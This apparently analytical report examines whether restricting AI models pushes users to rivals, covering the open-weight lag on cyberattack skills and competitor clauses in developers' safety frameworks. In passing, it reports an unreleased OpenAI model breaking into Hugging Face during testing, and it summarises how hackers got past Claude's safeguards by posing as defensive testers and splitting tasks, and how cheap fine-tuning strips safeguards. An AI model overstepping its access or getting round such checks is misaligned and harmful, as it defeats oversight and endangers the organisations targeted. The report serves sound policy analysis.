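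Customers returned to Anthropic or had never left, but they bought relatively little Fable. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* found that Fable made up 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic in the model's first month back, and 11.4% of their spending on Anthropic's models. These low shares may not reflect lasting damage from the suspension. Fable cost about twice as much as OpenAI's best model, and the analysts and investors whom Hammond spoke to mostly blamed the price and the availability of cheaper models that could do the work. Fable also returned with a cap on weekly use and handed coding and debugging tasks to an older model, according to *Quantitative Analysis*, so some customers who wanted the June version could not have gone back to it.

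All these figures describe ordinary customers, and an attacker who turned from Fable to GLM-5.2 would be invisible in them.

### Limits on companions and sexualised images

Character.AI makes chatbots that play fictional characters, and many of its users were teenagers. In October 2025, after lawsuits over the suicides of young users, it announced it would end open-ended chats for everyone under 18 by 25 November. It offered them other features instead, such as tools for making stories and videos. Teenagers could already find substitutes for the chats in general chatbots and many smaller companion apps.

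A rise in downloads of those apps would not prove displacement, because download counts don't include users' ages and the market for companions was growing anyway. Character.AI said that fewer than a tenth of its users had given an age under 18, so even if all of them had moved to a service as large as ChatGPT, they would have added little to its traffic. Teenagers can also stay on Character.AI by claiming to be adults, which is circumvention. The harm ratio could be above or below 1, because a general chatbot may flirt less than a character written as a boyfriend, while a small companion app may have no protections for minors at all.

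Image editing with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is a more revealing case because it shows what happens when one supplier becomes much laxer than the rest. Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X found that Grok would edit photographs of real women, and sometimes children, to show them in bikinis or sexual poses. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days. On 9 January xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, and a few days later it announced a block on edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

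Apps that "undress" people in photographs had existed for years, but Grok's three million images in 11 days look more like new use than like people refused by stricter chatbots switching from those apps. Grok was built into a network that people already had open, so they didn't need to look for a disreputable website. It was also free at first, and it posted the results in public, where others saw them and copied the idea.

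The jump, like the rise in Mexican homicides after the American rifle ban ended, suggests that the earlier restrictions had been preventing some such images from being made. Figures for the undressing apps over the same weeks would make this inference firmer, since a sharp fall in their use would mean that part of Grok's volume had moved from those apps. The estimate of three million also includes pictures that other chatbots might have agreed to make, such as some of adults who don't exist.

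### Malicious users who work with several models

The most direct evidence of bad actors changing suppliers comes from AI developers' reports on accounts they have closed for misuse. OpenAI wrote in its February 2026 report that malicious operations are seldom confined to one platform and may use different AI models at different stages. In one case, a user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused. Weeks later, the same user asked it to edit a progress report suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead.

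This case is about as close as anyone has come to observing a refused request reappear elsewhere. OpenAI could see it only because the user returned to ChatGPT, which had refused the request. The refusal did not stop the campaign, but the case doesn't show how much worse the campaign would have been with ChatGPT's help. It also doesn't show whether another model did the planning, since people planned such campaigns before chatbots existed.

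People may also use several models without having been displaced from one to another. OpenAI's October 2025 report describes propagandists who had ChatGPT write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video generators. They were using each tool for what it did best, and would probably have done so even if ChatGPT had never refused them anything.

Other attackers keep using the same model and get around its safeguards. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. They got past its safeguards by claiming to be doing defensive testing and by splitting the work into small tasks that each looked harmless. The hackers presumably had the skill and money to run any open-weight model, so even capable attackers may prefer getting around a better model's safeguards to using a worse model.

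Threat reports can't show how common each response to a refusal is, because a developer can't see what people do after they leave. Developers also choose which cases to publish, and a refused user who returns and describes their progress is more interesting to write about than one who just leaves.

### Quick substitutes and missing counts

The same selection affects the public episodes. OpenAI replaced Anthropic within hours, Chinese companies courted OpenAI's customers within a day, and GLM-5.2 followed Fable's withdrawal just as fast. Each became news partly because a rival stepped in. If a developer quietly refuses something and its users do something else instead of switching to a rival, no rival announces a migration programme and reporters have nothing to write about.

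These episodes show how quickly a company can make an offer when it already has a product. OpenAI had been preparing for classified work, the Chinese developers had models on sale, and Zhipu was testing GLM-5.2 before the government's order. If a developer restricted a capability that no rival yet had, users would have to wait until a rival copied it, and none of these episodes involved such a wait.

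The suspension of Fable comes closest to having the data needed to calculate a leakage rate, because daily traffic is available for hundreds of models. But estimates of Anthropic's loss range from zero to a trillion tokens a week, depending on the baseline. If the loss was a trillion tokens a week, counting all of Zhipu's gain as leakage would give a rate of about 200%, which is impossible if the gain consists only of use displaced from Anthropic.

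## Why copying makes AI different from cross-border shopping

A Philadelphian who drives to the suburbs for untaxed soda brings home one carload, and the next family has to make its own trip. By contrast, once a second AI developer has trained a comparable model, it can serve millions of people, and if it publishes the weights, anyone can copy them for little more than the cost of a download. Leakage from an AI restriction therefore depends more on whether anyone has built a substitute yet than on how much trouble each user will take.

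### What changes when a product can be copied

Distance did a lot to limit leakage in the border studies, but an open-weight model is as easy to download in Lagos as in Beijing. Copies of a model also never run out, as soda in a suburban store can, and the only continuing cost is the computing power to run them, which can be very cheap. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, estimates that one long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although the cheaper models also got less far.

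Leakage can also rise suddenly, because for many tasks a substitute is useless until it is good enough. The Last Ones, one of AISI's simulated corporate networks, takes 32 steps to break into completely. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the British institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released a month later, averaged step 17 and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. A criminal who needs the data at the end of the attack gains little from a model that stalls a third of the way through, but might be willing to run Kimi K3 ten times to get it.

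Finally, nobody can take back a model once its weights are public. Anthropic could switch off Fable for every customer, but no one could have done the same to GLM-5.2. AISI points out that a developer who publishes weights permanently gives up the ability to monitor use, ban users, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. American rifles that reached Mexico also stayed there, but rifles wear out and can't be copied. A downloaded model does become somewhat less dangerous, though, as people fix the software flaws it could have exploited.

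### How a capability reaches other developers

The simplest route is independent development. Other companies employ good researchers and buy chips, and Anthropic or OpenAI wouldn't slow their progress by refusing to sell something or to answer users' requests. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* says the simplest explanation for the strength of Zhipu's newest model is that the company is very good at its work, and that Zhipu has been developing the GLM series since 2021.

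Published research helps everyone who reads it. A developer can withhold a model and still publish the methods behind it. Even if the developer only announces a capability without publishing the methods, competitors learn that the capability is achievable.

In distillation, a developer trains its model on the outputs of another company's model. Safety restrictions can slow this down, because a model that refuses to write working attack code gives imitators no attack code to learn from. A model open only to selected organisations gives outsiders hardly any outputs. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so far behind American models at writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. In the joint assessment, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit in 41 tasks, while the leading American models achieved it in 20 on average.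 We would expect this kind of gap if Moonshot had learned partly from American models that refuse such requests. But the gap might also be due to less computing power or less practice in this area.

Someone who steals a model's weights immediately has an exact copy and can remove its safeguards. Preventing theft takes good security. Limiting the number of customers offers little protection, because the weights are on the developer's computers however few people use the model.

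Any of these routes can end in open release, when a developer publishes the weights of its own model. People who could never have trained such a model themselves can then use it.

### How long copying takes

Several groups have measured how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, whose weights are private. The newest result is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026). It tested Moonshot's latest model against Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which represented the closed frontier of June 2026, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the earlier ones, and the two performed about equally well. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November.

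CAISI, the US centre, reported its own tests in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai is another name for Zhipu. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, publishes an index of general ability and another of cyber skills, each combining many benchmarks. Barry used the cyber index in October in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?* draws on 17 benchmarks, eight of which are private. The table counts the months between releases for AISI's December result and CAISI's results.

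| Source | What it compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, December 2026 | Attacks on simulated networks | 4 to the model's release, 5 to its weights |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber index | 6–7 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tests | 4–7 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber tests | 4 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability | 6 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index | 4 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 |
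| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 |

The shorter lag estimates deserve some suspicion because the lag looks smaller on public benchmarks than on private ones. Developers can train on questions like those in a public test, deliberately or not, and a model trained this way looks closer to the frontier than it is. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 came within two points of Mythos Preview on a public test of graduate-level science questions. But on CAISI's private test of translating software between programming languages, it scored 42% to Mythos Preview's 80%. The science result also shows that some capabilities have no meaningful lag left, so withholding a frontier model would do little to hinder someone who needed only that kind of knowledge.

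All these estimates measure the copying lag from the closed model's release. Its developer must have reached the capability earlier, sometimes by months, so the full lag is longer than the figures in the table.

According to AISI, the cyber lag was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, then narrowed to the 4 to 7 months measured in July. AISI reported in December that the gap had broadly held since. That is somewhat surprising, because AISI had warned in July that its results did not predict whether open models would match the large jumps closed models made in the spring.

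### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

One of those jumps came from Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 and gave access only to selected organisations, because it could help attackers. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that a newer version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second simulated network, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. If restricting a model ever delays wider access to such capabilities, it should have done so here, because Anthropic was ahead and let very few others use the model.

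In the same month, AISI recorded a comparable jump in another hosted model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released to the public. CAISI later tested both models, along with Anthropic's publicly available Opus 4.8 and the open-weight GLM-5.2. ExploitBench tests how far a model can turn a known flaw in Chrome's code into a working attack, and CTF-Archive contains difficult hacking puzzles.

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
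|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 57% | 66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 71% |
| Opus 4.8 | 38% | 48% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21% | 39% |

GPT-5.5 was slightly better at the puzzles and clearly worse at building exploits. By July, four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones, according to the joint assessment. But CAISI tested the American models with their outer layer of safeguards switched off. A member of the public would have faced OpenAI's refusals and classifiers, so GPT-5.5 did not give attackers unrestricted access to all the abilities in the table.

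Open-weight models took longer. GLM-5.2 scored well under half of what Mythos Preview did on ExploitBench, which tests how well models exploit flaws. Some people thought in June that GLM-5.2 had already caught up. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, cited tests by the security company Semgrep and reported that it matched Mythos at finding bugs, but finding a flaw is easier than exploiting it. In a comment quoted by Aspen Digital, the security-testing company XBOW thought GLM-5.2 would have been the next Mythos if Zhipu had released it half a year earlier.

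The pattern repeated in August with GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws. But Barry's broader index put it level with the closed models of six or seven months earlier. If Barry counted back from the August announcement, GLM-5.3 matched the closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed.

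Kimi K3.1 Pro is the first open-weight model that AISI has found to match Mythos 5. AISI's announcement doesn't compare it directly with Mythos Preview, but Mythos 5 came later and is probably at least as capable. If so, the public could download a comparable model about seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The limited release therefore gained about that long before an open-weight competitor appeared, but a few weeks at most before a hosted one did. Which delay matters more depends mainly on how well OpenAI's safeguards held.

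### Would the rival have built it anyway?

Harmful use of Kimi K3.1 Pro counts as leakage from the restriction on Mythos only if it would not have happened on Kimi without the restriction. Suppose 100 attackers are using Kimi in December. If Anthropic had sold Mythos to everyone, 30 of them would have used it instead, and 70 would still have chosen Kimi because it is cheap and they can run it unobserved. The restriction displaced only the 30, since the other 70 would have caused the same harm with Kimi anyway.

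The restriction would be more to blame if it had caused Moonshot to build the capability in the first place, for example by leaving frustrated customers for it to serve. There is little sign of this. The lag for cyber skills was already shrinking before Anthropic limited access to Mythos, and it has been fairly steady since. Zhipu and Moonshot also had ample reason to make better coding models, and better coding ability brings considerable hacking ability. Independent development explains the timing well enough, though nobody can observe how fast these companies would have progressed if they had been able to buy and imitate Mythos from April.

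If a rival develops a capability independently, that limits how much good a restriction can do, because users who want the capability can get it once the rival's model is out. But the fact that the rival would have built it anyway is not evidence that the restriction made anything worse.

### A restriction whose leakage grows

The break-even condition compares a leakage rate with a harm ratio at one moment. If rivals are catching up, leakage changes from month to month, so the monthly effects have to be added up.

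Suppose a restriction's leakage rate rises evenly from zero to 100% over 12 months, so that after *t* months it is *t*/12. If the lost use would have caused one unit of harm a month and the harm ratio is R, the restriction averts 1 − R·*t*/12 units a month at that point. By month T, it has averted T − R·T²/24 units in total, for T up to 12. After month 12, leakage stays at 100% and each further month adds 1 − R units to the total.

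| Months since the restriction began | Total averted, harm ratio 1 | Total averted, harm ratio 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.3 | 3 |
| 8 | 5.3 | 4 |
| 12 | 6 | 3 |
| 18 | 6 | 0 |

If the rival is exactly as dangerous as the restricted developer, the restriction averts six months' worth of harm in its first year and makes no difference afterwards. If the rival is 1.5 times as dangerous, the restriction reduces harm only until month 8, when leakage reaches two-thirds. By then it has averted four months' worth of harm. After that it adds harm, which cancels one month's worth of the benefit by the end of the year and all of it by month 18.

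A developer facing the higher ratio would therefore do best to lift the restriction at month 8, provided that the displaced users come back. They may not, because someone who has already set up an unmonitored open-weight model has little reason to return to a monitored service. In that case, lifting the restriction recovers nothing and may attract new harmful users.

If leakage jumps from zero to 100% at month 6, the totals at months 12 and 18 are the same, but the best time to stop is month 6, when the restriction has averted six months' worth of harm instead of four. A developer that watches for a real substitute to arrive could in principle keep nearly all the benefit and avoid most of the harm from continuing the restriction. Monthly counts of how many customers have left would be a poor guide, because they would stay near zero until the jump.

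The example treats a month of harm in the first spring as equal to a month a year later. That is reasonable for scam emails, where delay changes little besides the timing. For cyberattacks, delay can reduce the later harm.

### Using the time

AISI calls the gap between closed and open models a preparation time, in which defenders can use the strongest hosted models before attackers get similar ones without safeguards. Anthropic organised the release of Mythos Preview around this idea. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to companies, including rival AI developers, to look for weaknesses. Cyber Security News reports that these companies had found more than 10,000 critical vulnerabilities by the project's first report.

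Finding a vulnerability protects nobody until someone writes a fix and users install it. Before then, the fix can even help attackers, because developers of open-source software often publish it in their code before the updated program reaches users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October study in which GLM-5.3 worked backwards from such fixes in Firefox and produced functioning one-click attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. A burst of 10,000 discoveries could therefore give many hints to anyone with a decent open-weight model, unless maintainers can deliver fixes sooner after publishing them.

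Some defenders are also much slower than others. Firefox updates itself on most computers, whereas a hospital may depend on equipment it can't take out of service. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, who says the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI replies in the same article that this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. Both are probably right about different targets, since seven months is plenty of time to fix a browser but very little to fix a hospital network.

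Suppose that defenders in the worked example use the delay to cut the harm from each attack by a third. A rival 1.5 times as dangerous as the restricted developer then does no more damage than that developer would have done without the new defences, so the losses in later months disappear. This advantage lasts until defenders would have made the same improvements anyway. Without such preparation, a restriction only postpones the harm, so the case for delaying a model's release is much stronger for cyber capabilities than for uses that nobody can defend against.

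### What slows copying or makes it safer

Competitors can copy precautions as well as capabilities. When Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 in August, it gave access only to selected security partners, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview. Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Zhipu also held back the weights while it finished safety work. By mid-October, Epoch AI was describing GLM-5.3 as the leading open-weight model, so the delay seems to have lasted about two months at most. If so, it usefully extended a lag of six or seven months.

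Moonshot's attempt was less successful. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut hacking data before releasing the weights. Yet the model equalled Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it refused no tasks and cost about $42 per successful attack. The model might have been even more dangerous without the cut. But general skill at programming and planning carries over to hacking, so the ability is hard to remove by leaving out one kind of data.

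Computing power is another obstacle for people who want to run a model at home. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed. Even at half a byte each, they fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. A user can rent the hardware or buy access from a company that hosts the model, and $42 per success would deter hardly any serious criminals. But both options leave a payment record and involve a supplier who might notice something. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the frontier within a year. So for someone who needs complete privacy and owns no special equipment, the lag may be closer to a year than to five months.

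An attacker's skill also matters, though less than it used to. The joint assessment concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and had already given it access to the network. The Last Ones also has nobody watching for intruders. Open release therefore probably gives more immediate help to experienced criminals, who can supply what the model lacks, than to novices, who may not know how to get into a network at all.

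Ordinary customers' preference for closed models also delays the spread of a capable open one, but it probably does little to slow determined attackers.

### Do restrictions on open models drive use out of sight?

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that restricting access to open-weight models may displace risk instead of reducing it. Countries and companies that can't train their own models would turn to unapproved tools, foreign providers or smuggled chips, and activity would move from places where someone can audit it to places where almost nobody can. Gomes objects to restriction "without governed alternatives", not to all restriction, and predicts that subsidised access to a monitored service would keep more users where their activity can be audited.

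Gomes's evidence doesn't measure this displacement. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, which shows that export controls on hardware can be evaded, but not what happens when someone restricts a model. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research company Gartner, 69% said their organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. Employees who do this get round their employer's rules, but the public services they use can still monitor requests and close accounts. Gomes also cites the two million models on Hugging Face and the popularity of programs for running models at home. Both would probably have grown without any restriction, because free models are useful.

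A more basic difficulty is that withholding a model's weights does not reduce supervision, because people who run open-weight models on their own computers are already unsupervised. They can switch to an older open model, which is weaker, or a competing one, which may be as strong, and remain unsupervised. They can also use a hosted service, where someone may be watching. Gomes's mechanism fits restrictions on *hosted* models much better, since those can send people from a monitored service to an unmonitored one. Hugging Face made that move when American models refused to analyse the attack on its systems. Vetted access, if granted quickly enough, might have kept it as a customer, which supports the part of the argument about governed alternatives.

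Gomes also doubts that withholding weights fixes the main weakness, that anyone who can retrain a model can strip out its safeguards. In a 2024 study that the paper cites, researchers did this to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's own retraining service, using ten examples and spending less than 20 cents. Developers who sell such a service do face this risk, but they can screen the examples that customers submit or close the service, and they can do neither for weights they have already published.

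The paper's remedy is to build controls into AI chips that make it possible to verify what kind of work the chips are doing. If this worked, it would cover open-weight models that no developer can monitor. Gomes concedes that existing chips would keep running for years without these controls, and that the plan depends on the few companies that make AI chips agreeing to cooperate.

People with reasons to hide don't always choose open-weight models, which they can run without the developer's supervision. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) summarises a New York Times report that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria have been using AI to plan attacks, and that most of the models they use are closed.

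## How developers' safety policies take rivals into account

Once a rival offers a comparable model, a developer may see little point in keeping its own restriction. Several developers have written this reasoning into their safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) counted thirteen organisations with a framework in October 2025. At least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) stated or implied that they measure marginal risk against competitors' models.

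### What the clauses allow

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) has the most detailed clause on rivals. The framework requires safeguards for models with High capability, which could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and Critical capability, which could open new ones. If another developer builds or releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. The table compares this clause with Google DeepMind's and with three stages of Anthropic's policy.

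| Policy | Situation | What the developer may do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | An "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe | Loosen its restrictions | Consult government authorities |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to May 2025 | Another developer passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
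| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Adjust its safeguards in that area | Confirm the facts rigorously, judge that overall risk will not meaningfully rise, announce the change, and stay stricter than the other developer |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Public models of similar capability have weaker security | Adjust its security level | None in the clause itself |
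| Anthropic, July 2026 | Industry-wide risk is high, but Anthropic's own addition to it is relatively low | Go ahead | Explain the comparison with rivals and, if it plays a major role, get approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body |

In 2023, the exception in Anthropic's safety policy covered only a desperate emergency. By 2024, one careless competitor near a threshold was enough to invoke it. The July 2026 version, which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December, has no such exception. Anthropic no longer promises to meet its full safety recommendations alone, so it has fewer commitments that might need an exception.

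Google DeepMind, by contrast, scaled back its clause about rivals. In February 2025 it wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. In September it removed that line and kept a narrower provision about securing model weights against theft. This provision is the easiest of the clauses to defend, because a thief gains little by stealing Google's model if anyone can download an equally capable one.

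Under Meta's 2025 framework, a model reaches the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. Taken literally, this definition means that if Meta and a rival released equally dangerous models on the same day, neither would be critical, because the catastrophe could happen with either one. Williams and colleagues think it is unclear how Meta applies the definition. Microsoft and Amazon compare a model with the tools already available, and Microsoft explicitly counts open-weight models among them.

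OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews launches, also considers rivals when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. It must take into account the baseline risk from other companies' models, including any public evidence of their safeguards. The four conditions in the table don't apply to this step, so a careless rival could affect an ordinary launch decision without OpenAI announcing an adjustment.

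### Anthropic's commitments about competitors

Anthropic's current policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals' actions from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic plans to keep or strengthen its present protections against chemical and biological weapons that someone with basic technical training could make, even if a competitor answers questions about nerve agents.

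Competitors matter more in Anthropic's policy when a model is "highly capable", meaning that it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress. An appendix lists commitments for three situations.

If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting once it believes it has lost its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at this level can make the same kind of argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, again delaying if necessary. If one competitor introduces a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a serious effort to copy it, but won't necessarily delay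 anything to do so.

Neither promise to delay applies when a careless competitor is close behind, which is the situation that worries people concerned about leakage. That situation is also likely. OpenAI had a model roughly comparable to Claude Mythos Preview within weeks, and if even one competitor has poor safeguards, the promise to match the careful ones no longer applies. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations, but it would decide at the time. The appendix resembles the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader takes only as much precaution as its lead allows.

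### The collective-action argument

Anthropic's earlier policy was stricter. According to GovAI, the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this commitment, citing a collective-action problem, in which restraint works if every company joins in but may fail if only one does.

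Anthropic reasons that society should care about the total risk from all developers. If Anthropic alone paused, it would remove only its own share of that risk. The pause might add more risk than it removed by letting careless developers take the lead and weakening Anthropic's research and influence.

The argument that a pause would increase risk depends mostly on the claim about research and influence. Even if every user moved to an equally dangerous rival, total harm would only stay the same. For the pause to increase risk, either the rivals must be more dangerous or Anthropic's place at the frontier must make other companies safer. Nobody has measured how much safer, and Anthropic is not the best judge because it earns billions from staying at the frontier. Its influence may also have come partly from its willingness to make strict promises, in which case dropping them would reduce that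 influence.

Another difficulty is that every developer can make the same argument. Suppose two companies would each pause if the other did, but each can see that the other is still training. Both carry on, and both can honestly give the other as the reason. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is meant to avoid this, but it requires strong evidence about all of them. The company admits that it will often lack enough information, and the promise doesn't require a delay when the evidence is unclear.

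*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post written to accompany the change, defends it by arguing that less had changed than people thought. The post rightly points out that Anthropic had not bound itself permanently. The company could always revise its policy, and had warned that it might drop important commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. But the old policy's exception applied only when a particular competitor had crossed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to. Anthropic conceded in the new policy that it gave up the general promise before that had happened.

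According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), the Future of Life Institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, criticised Anthropic in November for racing towards AI that can build itself. The collective-action argument is unlikely to persuade them, because they object to the race itself and the argument rests on the assumption that other developers will keep racing.

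### What a company would have to verify

A company needs to know three things before it lowers a safeguard because of a rival: that the rival's model has crossed the relevant capability threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that matching them would not meaningfully increase total risk. Williams and colleagues think each is very hard to establish.

Companies struggle to judge even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger protections because it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. A company judging a competitor's model may have to rely on announcements that exaggerate the model's abilities, and may miss safeguards that are secret or don't show in the model's answers. Public tests such as Gray Swan's have made comparisons easier since Williams and colleagues wrote, but a jailbreak test doesn't show whether the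 developer would soon have closed the attacker's account.

These mistakes are dangerous because a company that overestimates a rival's capability, or underestimates its safeguards, will think it may loosen its own safeguards. If a company had an 80% chance of being right on each of the three questions, and its errors were independent, it would get all three right only about half the time. Commercial pressure probably makes the errors less independent, since a company that wants to release a model has a reason to lean the same way on every question.

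The question about total risk depends on the kind of harm. For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues give three conditions under which total risk would stay the same if the two models are equally capable:

- Malicious users know about the rival's less protected model.
- They can switch to it with little trouble.
- They gain nothing from using both models together.

They rate the conditions about awareness and switching as questionable, and the condition about combining models as unlikely to hold.

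Suppose 100 people want help with an attack. A careful developer refuses all of them, and an equally capable rival refuses nobody. If 70 of them go to the rival, leakage is 70%, and the other 30 get no help. If the careful developer then drops its safeguards to match the rival, all 100 get help. Dropping them would be harmless only if leakage had already been 100%, and most estimates from other markets are well below that.

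### Why accidents grow with the number of users

A rival's carelessness is hardly an excuse for a developer's own accidents. An accident here is harm from a model that behaves in a way nobody intended, such as giving bad medical advice or encouraging a user's delusions. The people harmed were not looking for a dangerous model, so most of them would not have gone to the rival to find one.

Suppose a careful developer has 100 million users and its model causes two serious accidents per million users each year. A careless rival has 10 million users and causes ten per million. The yearly total is 300 accidents, of which the rival causes 100. If the careful developer lowers its safeguards to the rival's level, its own accidents rise from 200 to 1,000, and the total rises to 1,100. The rival is no more careless than before, but far more people are now exposed to weak safeguards.

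Williams and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the risk of people losing control of an AI system. If one risky model has a 1% chance of causing this, a second like it could roughly double the total risk. Two escaped models might also interact, perhaps by exchanging code, and become more dangerous than either alone.

Leakage arguments are therefore weakest for the harms that depend least on users' intent. If a company lowered its protections against dangerous medical advice because a rival's were poor, it would be using an argument about determined attackers to excuse harm to ordinary customers.

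### Sudden and gradual erosion

If many developers have clauses about rivals, one company's decision can start the race to the bottom that Williams and colleagues fear. OpenAI's clause requires it to stay stricter than the other developer, to prevent such a race, but the limit this sets may be very low. Suppose the laxest developer blocks half of all dangerous requests and two others each block 95%. If both of the others had OpenAI's clause, each could cut its blocking rate to just over half and still be stricter than the laxest. The only real obstacle would be the condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase, which is the hardest condition to check.

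Erosion can also be slow. If each of ten decisions raises total risk by 3%, none may look meaningful, but together they raise it by 34%. This can happen without any company defecting or panicking, because each can be right that its own decision adds little to the risk left by earlier ones. The public would also find a slow drift harder to notice than a sudden collapse, and so would be less likely to react.

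Other industries also compare risks, but usually to raise standards. Williams and colleagues mention a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be at least as safe as the state of the art. They find it hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to relax the rules because a competitor had caused more deaths.

The companies' best reply is that useless safeguards also harm people. If attackers are using an equally capable model that is free to download, a hosted service that refuses security questions may mainly obstruct defenders, as happened at Hugging Face. A developer that could never consider rivals' models would have to keep restrictions even after they stopped doing any good.

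The newer policies also contain some protection against gradual erosion. Anthropic must admit when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if it thinks its own contribution to total risk is small. It must publish a report on these risks every three to six months, so readers can in principle see whether total risk is rising. The weakness is that Anthropic measures the risks itself. Its policy requires an outside review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version omits important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one.

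This reply is quite strong for a capability that attackers can already download. It is much weaker when the rival's model is also a hosted service with some safeguards, and it does not apply to accidents.

### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

Developers may never use these clauses, so their past responses to burdensome precautions are also useful evidence. OpenAI faced such a choice in the summer of 2026, after one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face during testing and another, Astra, seemed to be approaching the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

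Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety.

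The new monitoring also required a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimates the amount at 20% of the computing power used to run the models being monitored. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes the monitoring as taking a fifth of the machine, which slightly overstates it because the estimate is not a share of all OpenAI's computing power.

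Rivals kept going, and Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 the same month. But OpenAI did not use their progress as a reason to continue. According to 智东西's *突发！OpenAI下一代模型Astra项目生变* (2026), its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the industry would eventually have to work together on common safety standards, and that OpenAI would act on its own until then.

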